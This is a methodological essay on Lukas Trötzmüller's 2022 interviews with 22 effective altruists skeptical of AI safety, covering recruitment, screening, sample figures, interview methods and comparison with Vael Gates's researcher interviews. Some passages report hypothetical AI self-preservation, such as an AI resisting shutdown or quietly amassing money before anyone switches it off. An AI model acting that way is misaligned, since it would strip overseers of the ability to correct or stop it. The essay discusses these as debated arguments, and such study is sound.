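# How Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 effective altruists skeptical of AI safety in 2022

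## The 2022 post and the purpose of the interviews

*Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, by Lukas Trötzmüller, collects objections to the view that advanced AI threatens human survival and deserves a large share of charitable effort. Trötzmüller gathered them by interviewing 22 effective altruists and published them on 18 July 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement. He wanted only skeptics, and each interviewee doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction, thought the movement overrated the problem, or both.

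Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members (EAs) try to find and act on the most effective ways to do good. Much of their debate is about which problems to take on. An introduction on the forum, *What is effective altruism?*, describes the usual test of whether a problem is big in scale, tractable and unfairly neglected, because an additional person can achieve most on such problems. A problem to which EAs direct money and careers is called a "cause area". *What is effective altruism?* by Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes giving to effective charities, describes groups that help people alive today and others that protect future generations or improve the welfare of animals. These areas compete, so an EA can accept that AI is dangerous and still object to its share of the budget. One interviewee objected in this way to prize money for imagining future AI worlds, asking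 how many children it could have saved.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The interviews focused mainly on harm from future systems that escape human control, and Trötzmüller's question about extinction excluded cases in which bad actors deliberately use AI as a tool. The debate was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. As examples of AI in 2022, the interviewees mentioned GPT-3, which generates text, and DALL-E, which generates images. Several of their objections concerned how far such programs were from AGI.

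Trötzmüller, an entrepreneur from Graz, Austria, co-founded the city's EA group and was president of EA Austria in 2021. By his own count, he had spent about 150 hours studying AI safety. He stated in the post that he began the project believing AGI posed a substantial existential risk within this century.

Trötzmüller started the interviews after casual conversations over several months with many EAs who doubted the importance of AI safety. He thought some of them reasoned well, while others relied on arguments that someone had already convincingly refuted in sources they had never seen, and had then "stopped thinking about it". He concluded that the movement needed more detailed discussion between skeptics and supporters of AI safety, and that there was demand for better communication of the case for it.

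That diagnosis is plausible for some skeptics, and two readers of the post offered anecdotes that support it. A commenter called niplav complained that people did not pass around the most rigorous treatments of AI risk, such as long reports by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, but allowed that a skeptic might not bother with a report of more than a hundred pages. Another commenter, Quadratic Reciprocity, was a former skeptic who thought that a short post by Cotra would have helped at the time because it tied the danger to the way machine learning works. In this commenter's view, the better-known writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was early and prominent in warning about AI risk, had not done this, and most acquaintances with real knowledge of machine learning had seemed unworried.

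But Trötzmüller already held the diagnosis when he began the interviews, and it shaped how he wanted the results to be used. He offered the list as a reference for designing AI safety communication within EA, a way to start conversations and a starting point for further research. He also asked readers to look behind each argument for a hint about how to communicate better. Better communication might answer some of the objections. One interviewee praised the reports of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and wanted AI safety researchers to make an equally clear and public case for their projects. Clearer writing would meet that request, if the case is there to be made. Another interviewee was suspicious because people in AI research were urging a charitable movement to fund the field that employs them, and clearer writing from the same people would probably not remove that suspicion.

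Trötzmüller's stated goal was to understand the interviewees' viewpoints, not to change their minds, and he raised counterarguments only where they helped him understand. He found a small number of the interviewees' arguments convincing and did not meaningfully change his position, though he came away with "a much deeper appreciation of the variety of counterarguments". The fact that he kept his position is weak evidence about the quality of the objections, because he already accepted the risk from AI and was collecting arguments instead of testing them, so he had little occasion to change his mind.

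### The follow-up projects

Trötzmüller ended the post with a call for collaborators and a few project ideas. The most ambitious was a public library of answers modelled on Skeptical Science, a website about climate change that John Cook founded in 2007. The site has more than 250 rebuttals of climate myths, written at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, according to *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions* (Cook, Winkler and colleagues, 2026). Trötzmüller particularly liked the different levels.

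A commenter called Marshall objected the next day. Marshall wrote that Skeptical Science exists largely to rebut misinformation, and that it can do so because climate scientists essentially agree that people are causing climate change. Marshall asked whether experts agree to the same degree about existential risk from AI, and whether anyone has thoroughly debunked the skeptics' strongest arguments. If either answer was no, Marshall argued, more foundational work in the style of the interviews should come first. The commenter also suggested that prominent skeptics and proponents debate each other in plain language.

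Eli Rose answered the first question on 20 July, saying that no such consensus exists. Rose explained that AI risk is not a field of study in the way climate science is, so it is unclear who the relevant experts would be. Rose thought technical AI researchers may be the best candidates, but they work on making progress on specific problems, which is different from forecasting how AI as a whole will develop and affect the world. Rose pointed to Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued there, in *AI Timelines*, that no field of experts is devoted to questions about when AI will transform the world. He compared relying on AI developers for the answer to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

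Karnofsky concluded from this that it was a mistake to wait for a consensus before acting, partly because there may be no time and partly because a claim attracts serious criticism only once people take it seriously. This helps Trötzmüller more than Marshall, since it is a reason to publish the case for AI risk. But Marshall's objection to presenting that case as a myth and its correction still holds, because Karnofsky's argument doesn't support that format. In a follow-up, Marshall agreed with Rose and made roughly the same distinction, saying that a campaign to educate skeptics fits a mature field with high consensus, while a young field gains more from engaging with them. Trötzmüller could have kept the part he liked, explanations at several levels of difficulty, and dropped the assumption that the skeptic is the one who needs correcting.

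Later evidence suggests that such a library is hard to get right even when there is a scientific consensus to draw on. Cook and colleagues asked visitors who reached a rebuttal through Google how far they agreed with one statement, either a climate fact or a climate myth, and asked again after they scrolled to the end. Of the 13,432 people who answered the first time, 6,261 answered the second. Agreement with the myths fell, but so did agreement with the facts, and the overall gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly half of the participants were already fully convinced of the science at the start. Unlike the three worst rebuttals, the three best clearly explained a fact that could replace the myth. In 2022, there was no agreed fact to replace many of the objections in Trötzmüller's list, such as the claim that AGI needs some ingredient nobody has yet identified.

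He did build something close to the library. In *AI Safety Arguments*, Trötzmüller (2023) announced an interactive guide on 1 February 2023, written with guidance from Vael Gates, who had interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. It appeared on the AI Risk Discussions website with 83 transcripts of Gates's interviews. Each main chapter opens with an argument. A reader who disagrees picks an objection from a list, reads a counterargument and records whether it seems plausible. Most of the objections came from Gates's AI researchers, so the 22 EAs contributed less to the guide than one might expect from the previous summer's plans. Its makers said they did not necessarily aim to convince, and they worried that readers who choose from a few options and then receive a lot of text against their choice may hold to it more firmly.

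The question hotline was a more modest idea. EAs who were curious about AI safety but not involved in it could ask questions and get suggestions for suitable reading. The organisation AI Safety Support already offered something similar to people thinking of entering the field.

Trötzmüller also wanted to repeat the interviews in more depth with a technique called Double Crux. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed it for pairs of people who disagree. The pair look for a second, usually more concrete statement on which they also disagree, and about which being wrong would change either person's mind on the original question. In CFAR's example, a disagreement over school uniforms depends on whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. If both people accept that their views depend on this, they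 can look for evidence.

The 2022 interviews came close to finding a double crux at least once. Some interviewees held that AGI was so far off that EA should spend less on it now. Trötzmüller asked what would follow if it came in 20 years, and one replied "let's invest a lot of effort", even if success was unlikely. So the date was a crux for that interviewee. To make it a double crux, Trötzmüller would have had to say whether a distant date would change his own mind too, but the interviews were designed for listening and did not require this of him. This limits how the list of objections can be used. People often hold a belief for several reasons at once, and CFAR describes cases in which someone has eight reasons, any five of which would be enough. Answering one objection may therefore leave the person's conclusion unchanged.

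### Why the aim decides the sample

Trötzmüller said his goal was a very broad overview of the skeptics' arguments, and he did not try to count how often each one came up. That goal calls for a different group of interviewees than an opinion poll does. *The Logic of Qualitative Survey Research and its Position in the Field* (Jansen, 2010) explains the difference. A statistical survey estimates how common something is in a population. It needs a probability sample, in which the researcher knows each member's chance of selection, because the margin of error depends on that. What Jansen calls a qualitative survey maps the variety within a population and ignores the frequencies. It needs a sample that covers the variety, so the researcher may choose people deliberately.

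Jansen illustrates the point with the colours of students' coats. Finding out what share of students wear red requires a random sample, but to find out which colours exist, it is better to look for unusual coats. A random sample would reveal them only if it were large. The same applies to arguments. If one skeptic in twenty holds a particular objection, the chance that a random sample of 22 skeptics includes nobody who holds it is 0.95 to the power of 22, or about 32 per cent. A sample of this size would therefore miss many rare objections, which may be the most interesting ones to someone collecting arguments.

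A second person with the same argument therefore adds little to Trötzmüller's list, though a pollster would need to count both. When a commenter asked whether the wording of his invitation had biased the sample, he replied that the sample was biased in many ways and that nobody should treat it as representative. His defence, that it was "an attempt to get a wide variety of arguments", is fair given his aim.

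The forum member Denise Melchin wrote that if Trötzmüller had wanted good arguments, he might have done better to focus on people with more exposure to the debate. She found the arguments he collected very mixed in strength, but still thought they were useful, especially to people who build the AI safety community and need to know what a varied set of EAs thinks.

For studies that look for variety, Jansen recommends starting with a small sample, sorting the first answers into categories, and then deliberately looking for people who fit none of them. The researcher should also set a rule for when to stop, for instance after five interviews in a row that bring nothing new. Trötzmüller reports neither a second search of this kind nor a stopping rule. The variety he captured depends heavily on who happened to see and answer his invitation.

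## How the interviewees were found and who they were

Trötzmüller invited people to be interviewed through four online groups: the r/EffectiveAltruism forum on Reddit, the Effective Altruism group on Facebook, and the EA Groups and EA Germany channels on the chat service Slack. He interviewed people who answered the invitation, so the sample of 22 was self-selected rather than random.

The four places attract different people. Anyone with a Reddit account can subscribe to the subreddit, which had about 22,000 subscribers on 1 January 2023, according to the resolution of *How many subscribers will the Effective Altruism subreddit have on January 1*, a forecasting question by the Metaculus user twsummer (2022). The EA Groups Slack, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), is closer to the core of the movement. CEA's sign-up form, *Join the EA Groups Slack!*, is for organisers and members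 of EA groups and for people who work or volunteer at EA organisations. *Effective Altruism in German*, a topic page by Jacob on the EA Forum, lists the EA Germany Slack as the group for the German EA community.

In a comment under the post, Trötzmüller explained that he first recruited on Reddit, then switched to Facebook. He did not say why, or how many interviewees came from each. Some people who answered the invitation were not interviewed because they replied too late or because of time zone differences, which probably excluded some people far from Europe.

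*Consolidated criteria for reporting qualitative research (COREQ)* (Tong, Sainsbury and Craig, 2007) is a 32-item checklist for interview and focus-group studies, designed mainly for health research. Its items include how researchers selected and approached people, how many took part, and how many refused or dropped out and why. Trötzmüller covers most of this, but he doesn't say how many people replied or how many he turned away because they were not skeptical enough. A forum post need not meet the standards of a medical journal, but these counts would have been easy to add, and without them readers can't tell whether the 22 were nearly everyone who replied or a small fraction.

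### The screening rule and the invitation

Trötzmüller screened potential interviewees with two questions. The first was whether the development of general AI can plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside deliberate misuse. The second was whether AI safety is overrated as a cause area within EA. He interviewed only people who answered "no" to the first question, "yes" to the second, or both.

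| Can AGI plausibly cause extinction? | Is AI safety overrated within EA? | Admitted? | Example of such a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | AGI is no threat to survival, so the money belongs elsewhere |
| No | No | Yes | Extinction is implausible, but AI could do enough other harm to justify the effort |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | AGI could kill everyone, but other dangers deserve more of the money |
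| Yes | No | No | AGI could kill everyone, and EA gives the problem the right attention or too little |

So a person could accept that AGI might wipe out humanity and still count as a skeptic in this study. The extinction question excluded deliberate misuse, which widened the group further. Someone who thought that terrorists might use AI to exterminate humanity, but that no AI would ever do so on its own, would answer "no" and qualify. The word "plausibly" also has no set probability, so two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could give opposite answers. Trötzmüller does not explain what he did with undecided people.

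Trötzmüller's invitation described a narrower group than his rule for including interviewees did. He asked readers whether they had heard of existential risk from advanced AI, and whether they thought the risk "small or negligible" and the concerns "overblown". He then said he was looking for EAs "who believe that AI safety gets too much attention and is overblown". He says this is only roughly what he wrote, so the wording may have varied from place to place.

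The invitation joined with "and" the conditions that the rule joined with "or". It fitted people who reject the risk and also think AI safety is overrated, as well as people who think extinction is possible but very unlikely and object to the attention it gets. It gave little encouragement to someone who finds extinction implausible but is content with AI safety's share of the budget, and it didn't suit someone who thinks the risk is high and the current work useless, though both would have qualified under the rule.

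On 19 July 2022, Vaidehi Agarwalla asked in a comment whether the wording had biased the sample. Agarwalla gave the example of people who are very worried about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) but don't think current approaches are tractable. On 21 July, a commenter called thecommexokid said they were one such person, believing that the risk is high and that only a major upheaval in the culture of the entire developed world would help.

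Trötzmüller replied to Agarwalla on 20 July that he had interviewed some people of this kind. He said he had also interviewed "quite a few" who worried about alignment but did not think it should get more resources, and that a lot of people had answered "yes" to the extinction question. The invitation therefore did not keep such people out, but he could not know how many it put off, because anyone who did not recognise themselves in the text would not have responded.

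His reply also suggests that he applied the rule somewhat loosely. Everyone who said "yes" to the extinction question should also have needed a "yes" to the priority question. But someone who doesn't want AI safety to get more resources may think it has about the right amount, not that it is overrated. One interviewee agreed that it was important to invest a lot in AI safety but thought current and expected resources were probably enough to fix the problem. Read strictly, that is an argument for keeping the budget as it is. Another called AI safety overrated because so many amazing people already worked on it, then encouraged others who wanted to join the field to "go for it".

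Trötzmüller had planned to publish statistics on the answers to both questions. He gave up because most people, when they discussed the priority question in detail, kept returning to the extinction question in complex ways, and he could no longer separate the two. Screening did not require separating them, since a doubt about either was enough for a person to be included. Without the statistics, the number of interviewees with each pair of answers is unknown, and he reports only that "a lot" of them accepted that AGI could plausibly cause extinction.

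### Time, experience and jobs

Trötzmüller published figures on three questions he asked the interviewees. The first was how much time they spent each week on EA activities, including a high-impact career, reading, thinking and meeting other EAs. The second was how much time they had spent in total reading, thinking, talking or hearing about AI safety. The third was whether they worked professionally with AI or machine learning (ML), the method by which programs learn from data. The percentages in the table are his, and the numbers of people are inferred from them.

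| Question | Answer | Reported share | People, if 22 answered | People, if 20 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly time on EA | 1 hour or less | 30% | 7 | 6 |
| | 2–5 hours | 35% | 8 | 7 |
| | More than 5 hours | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| | More than 20 hours | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| Total time on AI safety | Less than 10 hours | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| | 10–50 hours | 50% | 11 | 10 |
| | 100–150 hours | 25% | 6 | 5 |
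| | 150 hours or more | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| Professional work with AI or ML | No | 55% | 12 | 11 |
| | A small part of the job | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| | Yes | 25% | 6 | 5 |

The table needs two columns of people because the percentages don't match a group of 22. Every figure is a multiple of 5, but one person in 22 is 4.5 per cent, so 30 per cent would be 6.6 people. If all 22 interviewees answered and Trötzmüller rounded to the nearest whole per cent, only two of his eleven figures are possible, 50 per cent (11 people) and 55 per cent (12 people). Brown and Heathers published a general version of this check in 2017, called the GRIM test (for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"). It tests whether a reported mean or percentage is possible for a given number of people. *GRIM*, a guide to the software package scrutiny, which runs the test, shows how to apply it to percentages.

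This doesn't prove there was a mistake. According to *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), the test is reliable only if its assumptions are correct about rounding and about how many people each figure is based on, which may be fewer than the whole sample if some answers are missing. Neither assumption is certain here, and relaxing either one removes the problem. If Trötzmüller rounded to the nearest 5 per cent, all three sets fit 22 people. If only 20 people answered, all three fit exactly, without rounding. A group of 21 doesn't fit even with rounding to the nearest 5 per cent, because the shares for weekly time would then account for only 20 of them.

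Trötzmüller mentions neither rounding nor missing answers, so we can only guess whether his percentages are of 22 people or 20. Two weak hints favour 20. First, all three sets of percentages add up to exactly 100, whereas percentages rounded to the nearest 5 often add up to 95 or 105 (with 22 people, groups of 13, 3, 3 and 3 would come out as 60, 15, 15 and 15). Second, he names five occupations for the people who work with AI, and 25 per cent of 20 is five, though he introduces the list with "including", so he may have left out a sixth person's job. The choice matters little, because the two readings never differ by more than one person for any answer.

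The bands for time spent on AI safety are a bigger problem. No band covers 50 to 100 hours, although the shares add up to 100 per cent. Perhaps nobody was in that range and Trötzmüller drew the bands after he had seen the answers. "100–150" may instead be a slip for "50–150", in which case a quarter of the group may have had less experience than the figures suggest. Someone with exactly 150 hours, the amount Trötzmüller himself had, fits two bands. The weekly figures have a smaller problem. "More than 5 hours" includes "more than 20 hours", so it must mean 5 to 20 for the shares to add up.

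If the figures are accurate, the interviewees were mostly on the edges of the movement. About two thirds spent five hours a week or less on EA, and 30 per cent spent an hour or less. Since a high-impact career counted as EA time, anyone with a full-time job of that kind should have been in the top band, but only three people were. Trötzmüller does not say how he established that someone was an EA, and he may have taken people's word for it. One interviewee described how AI safety looked "from an outsider point of view" and wondered whether this was a basic misunderstanding of EA.

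Their experience with AI safety varied more. Sixty per cent had spent 50 hours or less on it, while 40 per cent, or eight or nine people, reported at least 100 hours. Unless the 100-hour figure is a misprint, Trötzmüller had therefore already interviewed some of the people with more exposure who Denise Melchin suggested might have supplied better arguments. The interviewees were estimating from memory how much time they had spent over years of scattered reading and conversation. Their answers can distinguish a newcomer from someone who has followed the debate closely, but probably not 90 hours from 110.

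Nearly half of the interviewees worked with AI at least a little. Among those who answered with a plain "yes", Trötzmüller lists an AI developer, a PhD student in computational neuroscience, a data scientist, an ML student and an AI entrepreneur, but no AI safety researcher. He counts professional work broadly, since two of the five were students and computational neuroscience is mainly about modelling the brain.

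A few more of the interviewees' backgrounds can be learned from their objections. One was a translator who regularly had to correct the errors of translation software, another worked in medicine, and another drew on experience working in development. The translator is hard to classify under the question about jobs, because it doesn't distinguish people who build AI systems from people who use them.

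The figures also describe only the group as a whole. A commenter called jacobpfau wanted to know which arguments were common only among people with little experience of ML or AI safety, because if basic engagement makes an argument less appealing, there is little need to work on better answers to it. Trötzmüller would have had to link each person's experience to their objections to answer this. He also doesn't report how the answers to his questions overlapped, so we don't know whether the people who worked with AI were the ones who had spent 100 hours on AI safety.

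Trötzmüller does not report age, gender, country or education. Tong and colleagues ask researchers to report the important characteristics of a sample, such as demographic data. For a study of what people think about AI, time spent on the subject is arguably more important than age. Country would still have been useful, because one of the four places he recruited from was German and time zones had already prevented some interviews.

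## How the interviews were run and the objections sorted

Trötzmüller writes that the interviews centered on the two screening questions, but he doesn't list what else he asked about AI. The best evidence of how he interviewed is in the list of objections, where he printed 13 of his own questions in square brackets. In seven of them, he raises a counterargument, such as by asking whether an AI could hire someone through the internet. In four, he asks for a clarification or an example.

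Some of the counterarguments drew out a reason the interviewee had not yet given. One person thought that no AGI could get the money to expand quickly. Trötzmüller asked whether it could make a lot of money on the stock market. The interviewee said yes, but thought this would cause a financial collapse. The interviewee also thought the AI would need years to understand the market, and that by then someone would have noticed and switched it off. So this objection depended at least as much on people noticing in time as on money.

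One interviewee doubted that a machine would try to prevent its own shutdown. It would first have to learn that staying on helped it reach its goal, and the interviewee thought this could happen only if its developers had made a serious mistake in training, such as giving it a low score whenever someone turned it off. Trötzmüller pressed the point (he does not print the question), and the interviewee agreed that an AI could carry out a plan with several steps, but said that avoiding shutdown could not be one of them in anything like the machine learning of the time. The interviewee argued that models learn from training data or simulated play, so the possibility of shutdown cannot enter a model's objective unless the simulations penalise it.

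The follow-up turned a general doubt into a specific claim about training, which a supporter of AI safety would dispute. The usual reply is that an AI able to plan could work out that it can't finish a task once it is off, even if no one had penalised shutdown. Trötzmüller doesn't include this reply, which fits his aim of understanding people instead of persuading them, but it means readers can't tell whether the interviewee had an answer to this objection.

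At least one of his questions was leading. An interviewee said that people who have put effort into AI risk, and gained status from it, use their intelligence to justify the work. Trötzmüller asked whether the interviewee would call this "motivated reasoning", and the interviewee said "Yeah". He printed that question, so readers can see that the term was his. Most entries appear without a question, so readers usually can't tell which objections people volunteered and which they gave when asked for more.

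Trötzmüller does not report how long the interviews lasted, whether he held them by video, telephone or text, whether he used a fixed list of questions, whether he recorded them, or whether he paid anyone. The checklist by Tong and colleagues lists the question guide, the duration and any recording as things to report. He probably held most of the interviews live, since time zones ruled some out and he mentions interviewees who "spoke verbosely". A few passages look typed, though. One begins with "Ergo", and another labels its conditions a) and b).

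### From speech to page

Most of the entries are direct quotes that Trötzmüller cleaned up slightly. When someone spoke at length, he sometimes suggested a shorter version and asked the speaker to approve it. This helps prevent misunderstanding, though a person may accept a summary out of politeness or because it is better put than what they said. He does not mark which entries are summaries, so readers can't rely on the exact wording of any entry.

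He then placed each statement under a heading, with direct follow-ups by the same person as sub-points. He does not mention asking interviewees to approve the headings. He took responsibility for any arguments that made less sense as rearranged bullet points than in the original interview.

A few entries appear to contain slips of speech or transcription. One interviewee, arguing that companies keep AI under human supervision, says that commercial AI is "usually unsupervised", the opposite of the point. Another refers to "state learning" while discussing statistical learning. Trötzmüller published no recordings or transcripts, so readers can't check whether the speaker or the editor made the mistake. He warned readers that some arguments might contradict themselves or contain factual errors, and he kept such arguments because he considered them useful data about what people believe.

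Some interviewees argued against their own position, and Trötzmüller kept these remarks only where they helped to explain the main point. The interviewees may therefore come across as more certain than they were. One remark he kept came from a person who wanted more work on the dangers of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) but acknowledged that such work does less to prevent extinction.

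The second cut removed general arguments about longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, unless they related to AI safety. This keeps the list on its subject, but it can leave out people's main reasons for thinking AI safety is overrated. For example, if someone held that view mainly because they prioritize people alive today, but also mentioned that AI progress seemed slow, only the second reason would appear in the list.

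### The two-part list

Trötzmüller divided the objections into two parts. Part 1 has 20 headings for reasons existential risk from AGI seems implausible, and Part 2 has 17 for reasons AI safety might be overrated within EA. He did not group the headings further, but they fall roughly into eight themes.

| Part | Theme | Headings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI is far off, or its abilities will be limited | 7 | Scientists must understand the brain before anyone can build AGI |
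| 1 | An AI would find it hard to cause a disaster | 5 | Without a body, it can do little in the physical world |
| 1 | AI will stay under control or share human values | 5 | Someone can switch it off |
| 1 | Other reasons | 3 | Most people are not alarmed |
| 2 | AI safety has enough people or money | 3 | Excellent people already work on it |
| 2 | Other problems deserve more of the resources | 5 | AGI is distant, so nuclear war and bioweapons come first |
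| 2 | Current work is misdirected or unlikely to help | 5 | Small institutes have no direct access to the leading models |
| 2 | The evidence, communication or community is weak | 4 | The concern comes from a few respected thinkers |

Thirteen of the 37 headings contain a single entry. Trötzmüller wanted variety, so it makes sense to give an unusual argument its own heading instead of losing it in a broader one. A researcher who wanted to count opinions would probably have merged some of these headings into larger categories.

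The division into two parts works less well. "Alignment is impossible" is a heading in Part 1, but being unable to align AI is hardly a reason to think extinction implausible. This objection is closer to "Rogue Researchers" in Part 2, where an interviewee argues that we can't meaningfully reduce the risk because nobody can stop a determined researcher from building AGI. Part 1 also includes the argument that AI's benefits might outweigh its risks, which someone could accept while still thinking the risks are large.

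The two parts follow the two screening questions. Trötzmüller dropped his planned statistics because he could not keep the answers to those questions apart, and some individual entries mix them too. Under "I want more evidence" in Part 2, one person doubts that AI will ever eradicate humanity because earlier predictions were so often wrong, which is almost exactly the first heading of Part 1. An interviewee in Part 1 lists what they would have to believe before taking AGI seriously, including that action today can reduce the danger and that we can work out which action to take. Those conditions concern whether the work is worth funding, as well as whether the danger is real.

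Trötzmüller could still sort the material because he was sorting statements, and he could put each one under whichever heading seemed most useful. To produce statistics, he would have had to classify each person. He could have counted mixed or unclear answers separately, but he would have needed a rule for recognising them.

Trötzmüller doesn't describe any rules for sorting the objections into his list. In interview research, coding means labelling passages by a stated set of categories so that researchers can compare or count them. Researchers often define the categories in a codebook and have a second person label some passages independently to see whether the labels match. Trötzmüller reports no codebook, second coder or counts, and says only that he summarised the results qualitatively and made sure to cover every argument well enough. Without transcripts, nobody else can repeat the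 sorting or check whether he left an argument out.

A commenter, Yonatan Cale, praised the post as "nice quality user research", which is a fairer standard for it than academic interview research. A designer collecting complaints about a product needs to know what the complaints are, but doesn't need proof that two people would sort them the same way. Another commenter, Raphaël S, suggested mapping the points and their counterarguments in Kialo, a web app, and offered to organise a session for this with an AI safety novice group. Such a map would probably have revealed some of the overlaps, because the people building it would have had to decide whether similar entries were the same argument.

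### Why the entries cannot be counted

Trötzmüller warns that a heading with many bullet points is not necessarily a popular objection, because the points sometimes all come from one interviewee and sometimes each come from a different person. The ten passages under the heading about a "missing ingredient" appear to come from only two people, and there are that many partly because he was curious and questioned both at some length.

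There are also duplicates. Under the heading on power and resources, an interviewee grants that a supercomputer using megawatts of power might produce AGI, but asks whether anyone could justify using it for that when it could be doing "literally anything else". The same remark appears two entries later with one word changed. Trötzmüller almost certainly pasted one statement twice while rearranging his material, so a count of the bullet points would include it twice.

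The other case is less clear. An entry under the heading on slow progress argues that AI has advanced too slowly for anyone to expect it to match humans soon. Another, under the heading on neuroscience, begins with the same ten words ("The speed of AI development so far does not warrant") and reaches the same conclusion, then adds that AGI must wait until we understand the brain. Trötzmüller probably used one person's remark twice because it supports both headings. That is acceptable in a list of arguments, but anyone counting people would need to know whether both entries came from one person.

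Labels such as "Interviewee 7" would have let readers count how many people contributed to each heading and see which objections tended to occur together, without revealing anyone's name. One item on Tong and colleagues' checklist is whether the researchers identify each quotation, for example by participant number. The commenter jacobpfau asked which arguments were most common and which were most often the interviewee's crux, and got no reply in the thread.

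Roddy MacSween proposed another method, which was to ask skeptical and worried EAs to rank the arguments and then compare the two groups' top choices. This would work with the existing list once the duplicates were removed. It would measure how persuasive people find each argument when they read it, not how many would have thought of it themselves.

### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

To get counts, Trötzmüller would have needed random selection and a more neutral invitation, as in Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers, and the results would still have been uncertain. According to the project page *Interviews*, 92 of the researchers were randomly selected from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and the other five were outside recommendations. Gates's invitation did not mention AI safety, whereas Trötzmüller's described the opinion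 he was looking for. But Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 per cent of the conference researchers replied, and thought this favoured friendly people who had time and wanted to help or to earn the fee. With so few replies, the conference researchers who took part were not a random sample, even though they had been invited at random.

Gates first published 11 of the interviews with AI researchers. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) gives most of the details about Gates's method that Trötzmüller's post omits about his own. Gates held semi-structured conversations of 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom with paid participants who had answered an unsolicited email. Gates also shared the approximate script and some notes. The other 86 interviews belonged to an academic study supervised by an ethics board. Gates did not at first plan to release those transcripts, but later asked the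 participants for permission, and 72 agreed.

Gates also took a different approach to the conversation, laying out reasons to worry about advanced AI and asking the researchers whether they found the arguments valid. One was the argument that a highly intelligent system would have an incentive to avoid being shut down, which Trötzmüller's interviewee had disputed. Putting the same argument to nearly everyone makes the answers easier to compare, but it may also change them. Of the 82 researchers who answered a follow-up email five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Trötzmüller reports no follow-up with his 22 interviewees. A commenter, Kabir Kumar, wondered in November 2023 how many of them had changed their minds, but nobody answered.

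Gates's team tagged common responses in the transcripts so that they could be counted. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did the tagging and Maheen Shermohammed the analysis, according to the announcement of the *AI Risk Discussions website*. The results showed that 75 per cent of the researchers said at some point that AGI would eventually arrive, and that 11 people described it as less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Trötzmüller lists a similar objection but gives no count for it. The 11 are only the people who happened to raise the point, and others might have agreed if Gates had asked them.

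The team acknowledged two large weaknesses. Gates did not ask every researcher every question, and sometimes skipped one because the person seemed uninterested. The tagging was also somewhat haphazard. Huang did most of it, while Gates helped and occasionally made corrections but did not check all the tags. Neither worked blind, so what they knew or expected of a participant could have influenced their tags. The tags had no detailed definitions, though readers could look up sample quotes for most of them.

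Gates's team also got mixed answers. For some comparisons, they counted anyone who ever called the alignment argument valid as accepting it, whatever else that person said. (This is the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.) By that rule, 55 of the 95 researchers who answered accepted the argument and 40 did not. But 58 had called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 must have said both. If the team had counted those people as rejecting the argument, at most 37 would have accepted it, so whether a majority found it valid depends on the rule. Trötzmüller would have faced the same kind of choice with his two screening questions, and in a group of 22, a few ambiguous people could have changed the result just as much.

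### The interactive guide of 2023

The guide Trötzmüller wrote with Gates was meant to cover the arguments people mentioned most often. He could not tell from his own list which those were, which may be one reason he drew mostly on Gates's interviews. The guide was also aimed at AI researchers, the group Gates had interviewed.

This time he divided the guide into five chapters instead of two parts: when AGI will arrive, the alignment problem, the incentive to avoid shutdown and other limits, how AI might be dangerous, and whether to work on safety. A reader who thinks AGI is centuries away can say so in the first chapter and still go on to the others. This suits people with several kinds of doubt better than the 2022 division did, because they don't have to decide whether a doubt is about the risk itself or about its share of the budget.

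The chapter on how AI might be dangerous contains no counterarguments because its makers intended it as a short interlude, though they considered expanding it later. Several of the 2022 objections would fit best there, such as the claims that an AI without a body can do little harm and that millions of cooperating people are stronger than one machine.

Trötzmüller thought parts of the guide's argument could be more rigorous. He and Gates also doubted that an interactive text could replace a real conversation, and wondered whether its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. Arkose, a nonprofit, used conversation to try to draw experienced machine learning professionals into AI safety research. It held one-on-one calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of funding. Of those who gave feedback right after their first call, 78 per cent said it had accelerated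 their involvement in AI safety. But only about half gave feedback, and all of them had agreed to a call, so the figure doesn't show whether conversation works better than a guide.

The guide also collects readers' answers, and on the last page readers can compare their own with those of the average visitor. A commenter, Peter Slattery, found the format engaging but suggested showing the results as percentages and stating how many people had completed the guide.

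## What 22 volunteers can and cannot show

Trötzmüller conceded in the comments that his choice of places to recruit, time zones and late replies had all biased his sample. The choice of places probably matters more than time zones. Someone who drifted away from EA because of its growing interest in AI is unlikely to read a Slack channel for EA groups, and might have had an objection worth recording. Time zones may have excluded some skeptics in Australia, but there is little reason to think that Australians have objections nobody in Europe shares.

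His defence was that he wanted variety. Whether 22 people are enough for that is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### The chance of hearing a view at least once

If a share *p* of all skeptics hold an objection, the chance that at least one of 22 skeptics drawn at random holds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^22.

| Skeptics who hold the view | Chance that at least one of 22 holds it | Interviews needed for a 90% chance |
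|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 99% | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 22 |
| 1 in 20 | 68% | 45 |
| 1 in 50 | 36% | 114 |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 230 |

So the defence works well for common objections and badly for rare ones. If twenty objections were each held by one skeptic in twenty, 22 interviews with randomly chosen skeptics would turn up 13 or 14 of them on average. That is a good result for 22 conversations, but it would still miss about a third of the objections.

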